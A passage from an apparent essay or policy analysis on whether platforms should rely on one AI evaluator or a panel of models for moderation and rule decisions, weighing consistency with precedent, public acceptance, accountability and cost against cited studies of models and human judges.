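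The effects were smaller and less consistent on value questions, such as policy preferences. That is somewhat reassuring for norm decisions, but users may treat "Does this break the rule?" as a question of fact. Lee and Lee suggest labels showing whether agents share tools, memory or sources. A platform could also show how often its evaluators make the same mistakes. The experiment didn't test whether such labels work.

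#### Precedent and public acceptance

Consistency is the strongest argument for using one evaluator. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 had to decide which law applied to a car accident, in an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had previously run with human judges. It reached the legally correct outcome every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. A companion paper, *Judge AI* (2026), used a war crimes case and varied the strength of the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. A model again followed precedent more closely than human judges did, but the researchers asked whether this made it a better or worse judge. Some of the judges' departures from the law may have reflected sympathy or a sense of justice, although *Silicon Formalism* counted every departure as an error.

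GPT-5's record also doesn't show that a panel would be less consistent. Three evaluators that always followed precedent would always agree. A panel can be inconsistent when its members use precedent differently, which seems common. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested how seven models decided requests under written rules after seeing similar past cases. Four tended to follow the recorded outcomes of close variants. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not, and with one set of cases Sol moved away from the recorded outcomes.

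An evaluator may be right to ignore a past outcome if the written rule already settles the request. When the researchers gave only the facts of past cases and left out the outcomes, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after reading cases that deserved approval than after reading cases that deserved denial. Putting precedents in a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee consistency, even with one evaluator, and it might increase disagreement on a mixed panel.

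People may not accept decisions even when they are consistent. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that consistency can improve efficiency while undermining substantive justice, and that acceptance depends on the task and on who is affected. It cites a finding that 96% of respondents thought AI representation of clients in court "goes too far". That finding concerns AI advocates rather than judges, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer three AI judges to one.

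#### Responsibility and cost

A single evaluator also makes it easier to trace responsibility for a bad decision. When three models vote, each model's maker can point out that its model was outvoted or that the other two would have reached the same verdict without it. Törnberg proposes holding identifiable people or organisations accountable and keeping records of what each agent did. The platform that removes a comment should answer for the removal, however many models it consulted. Using one model doesn't guarantee that the platform will do so, since it can still blame the model's maker.

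Using one evaluator for routine cases is also cheaper. A platform could have one model review ordinary comments, send appeals to a panel of different models, and have people make the final decision on disputed standards. The first model would have to follow the appeal body's published rulings, much as a trial judge follows a higher court. Writers who never appeal would still depend on one evaluator, and those with the least time or confidence may be the least likely to appeal.
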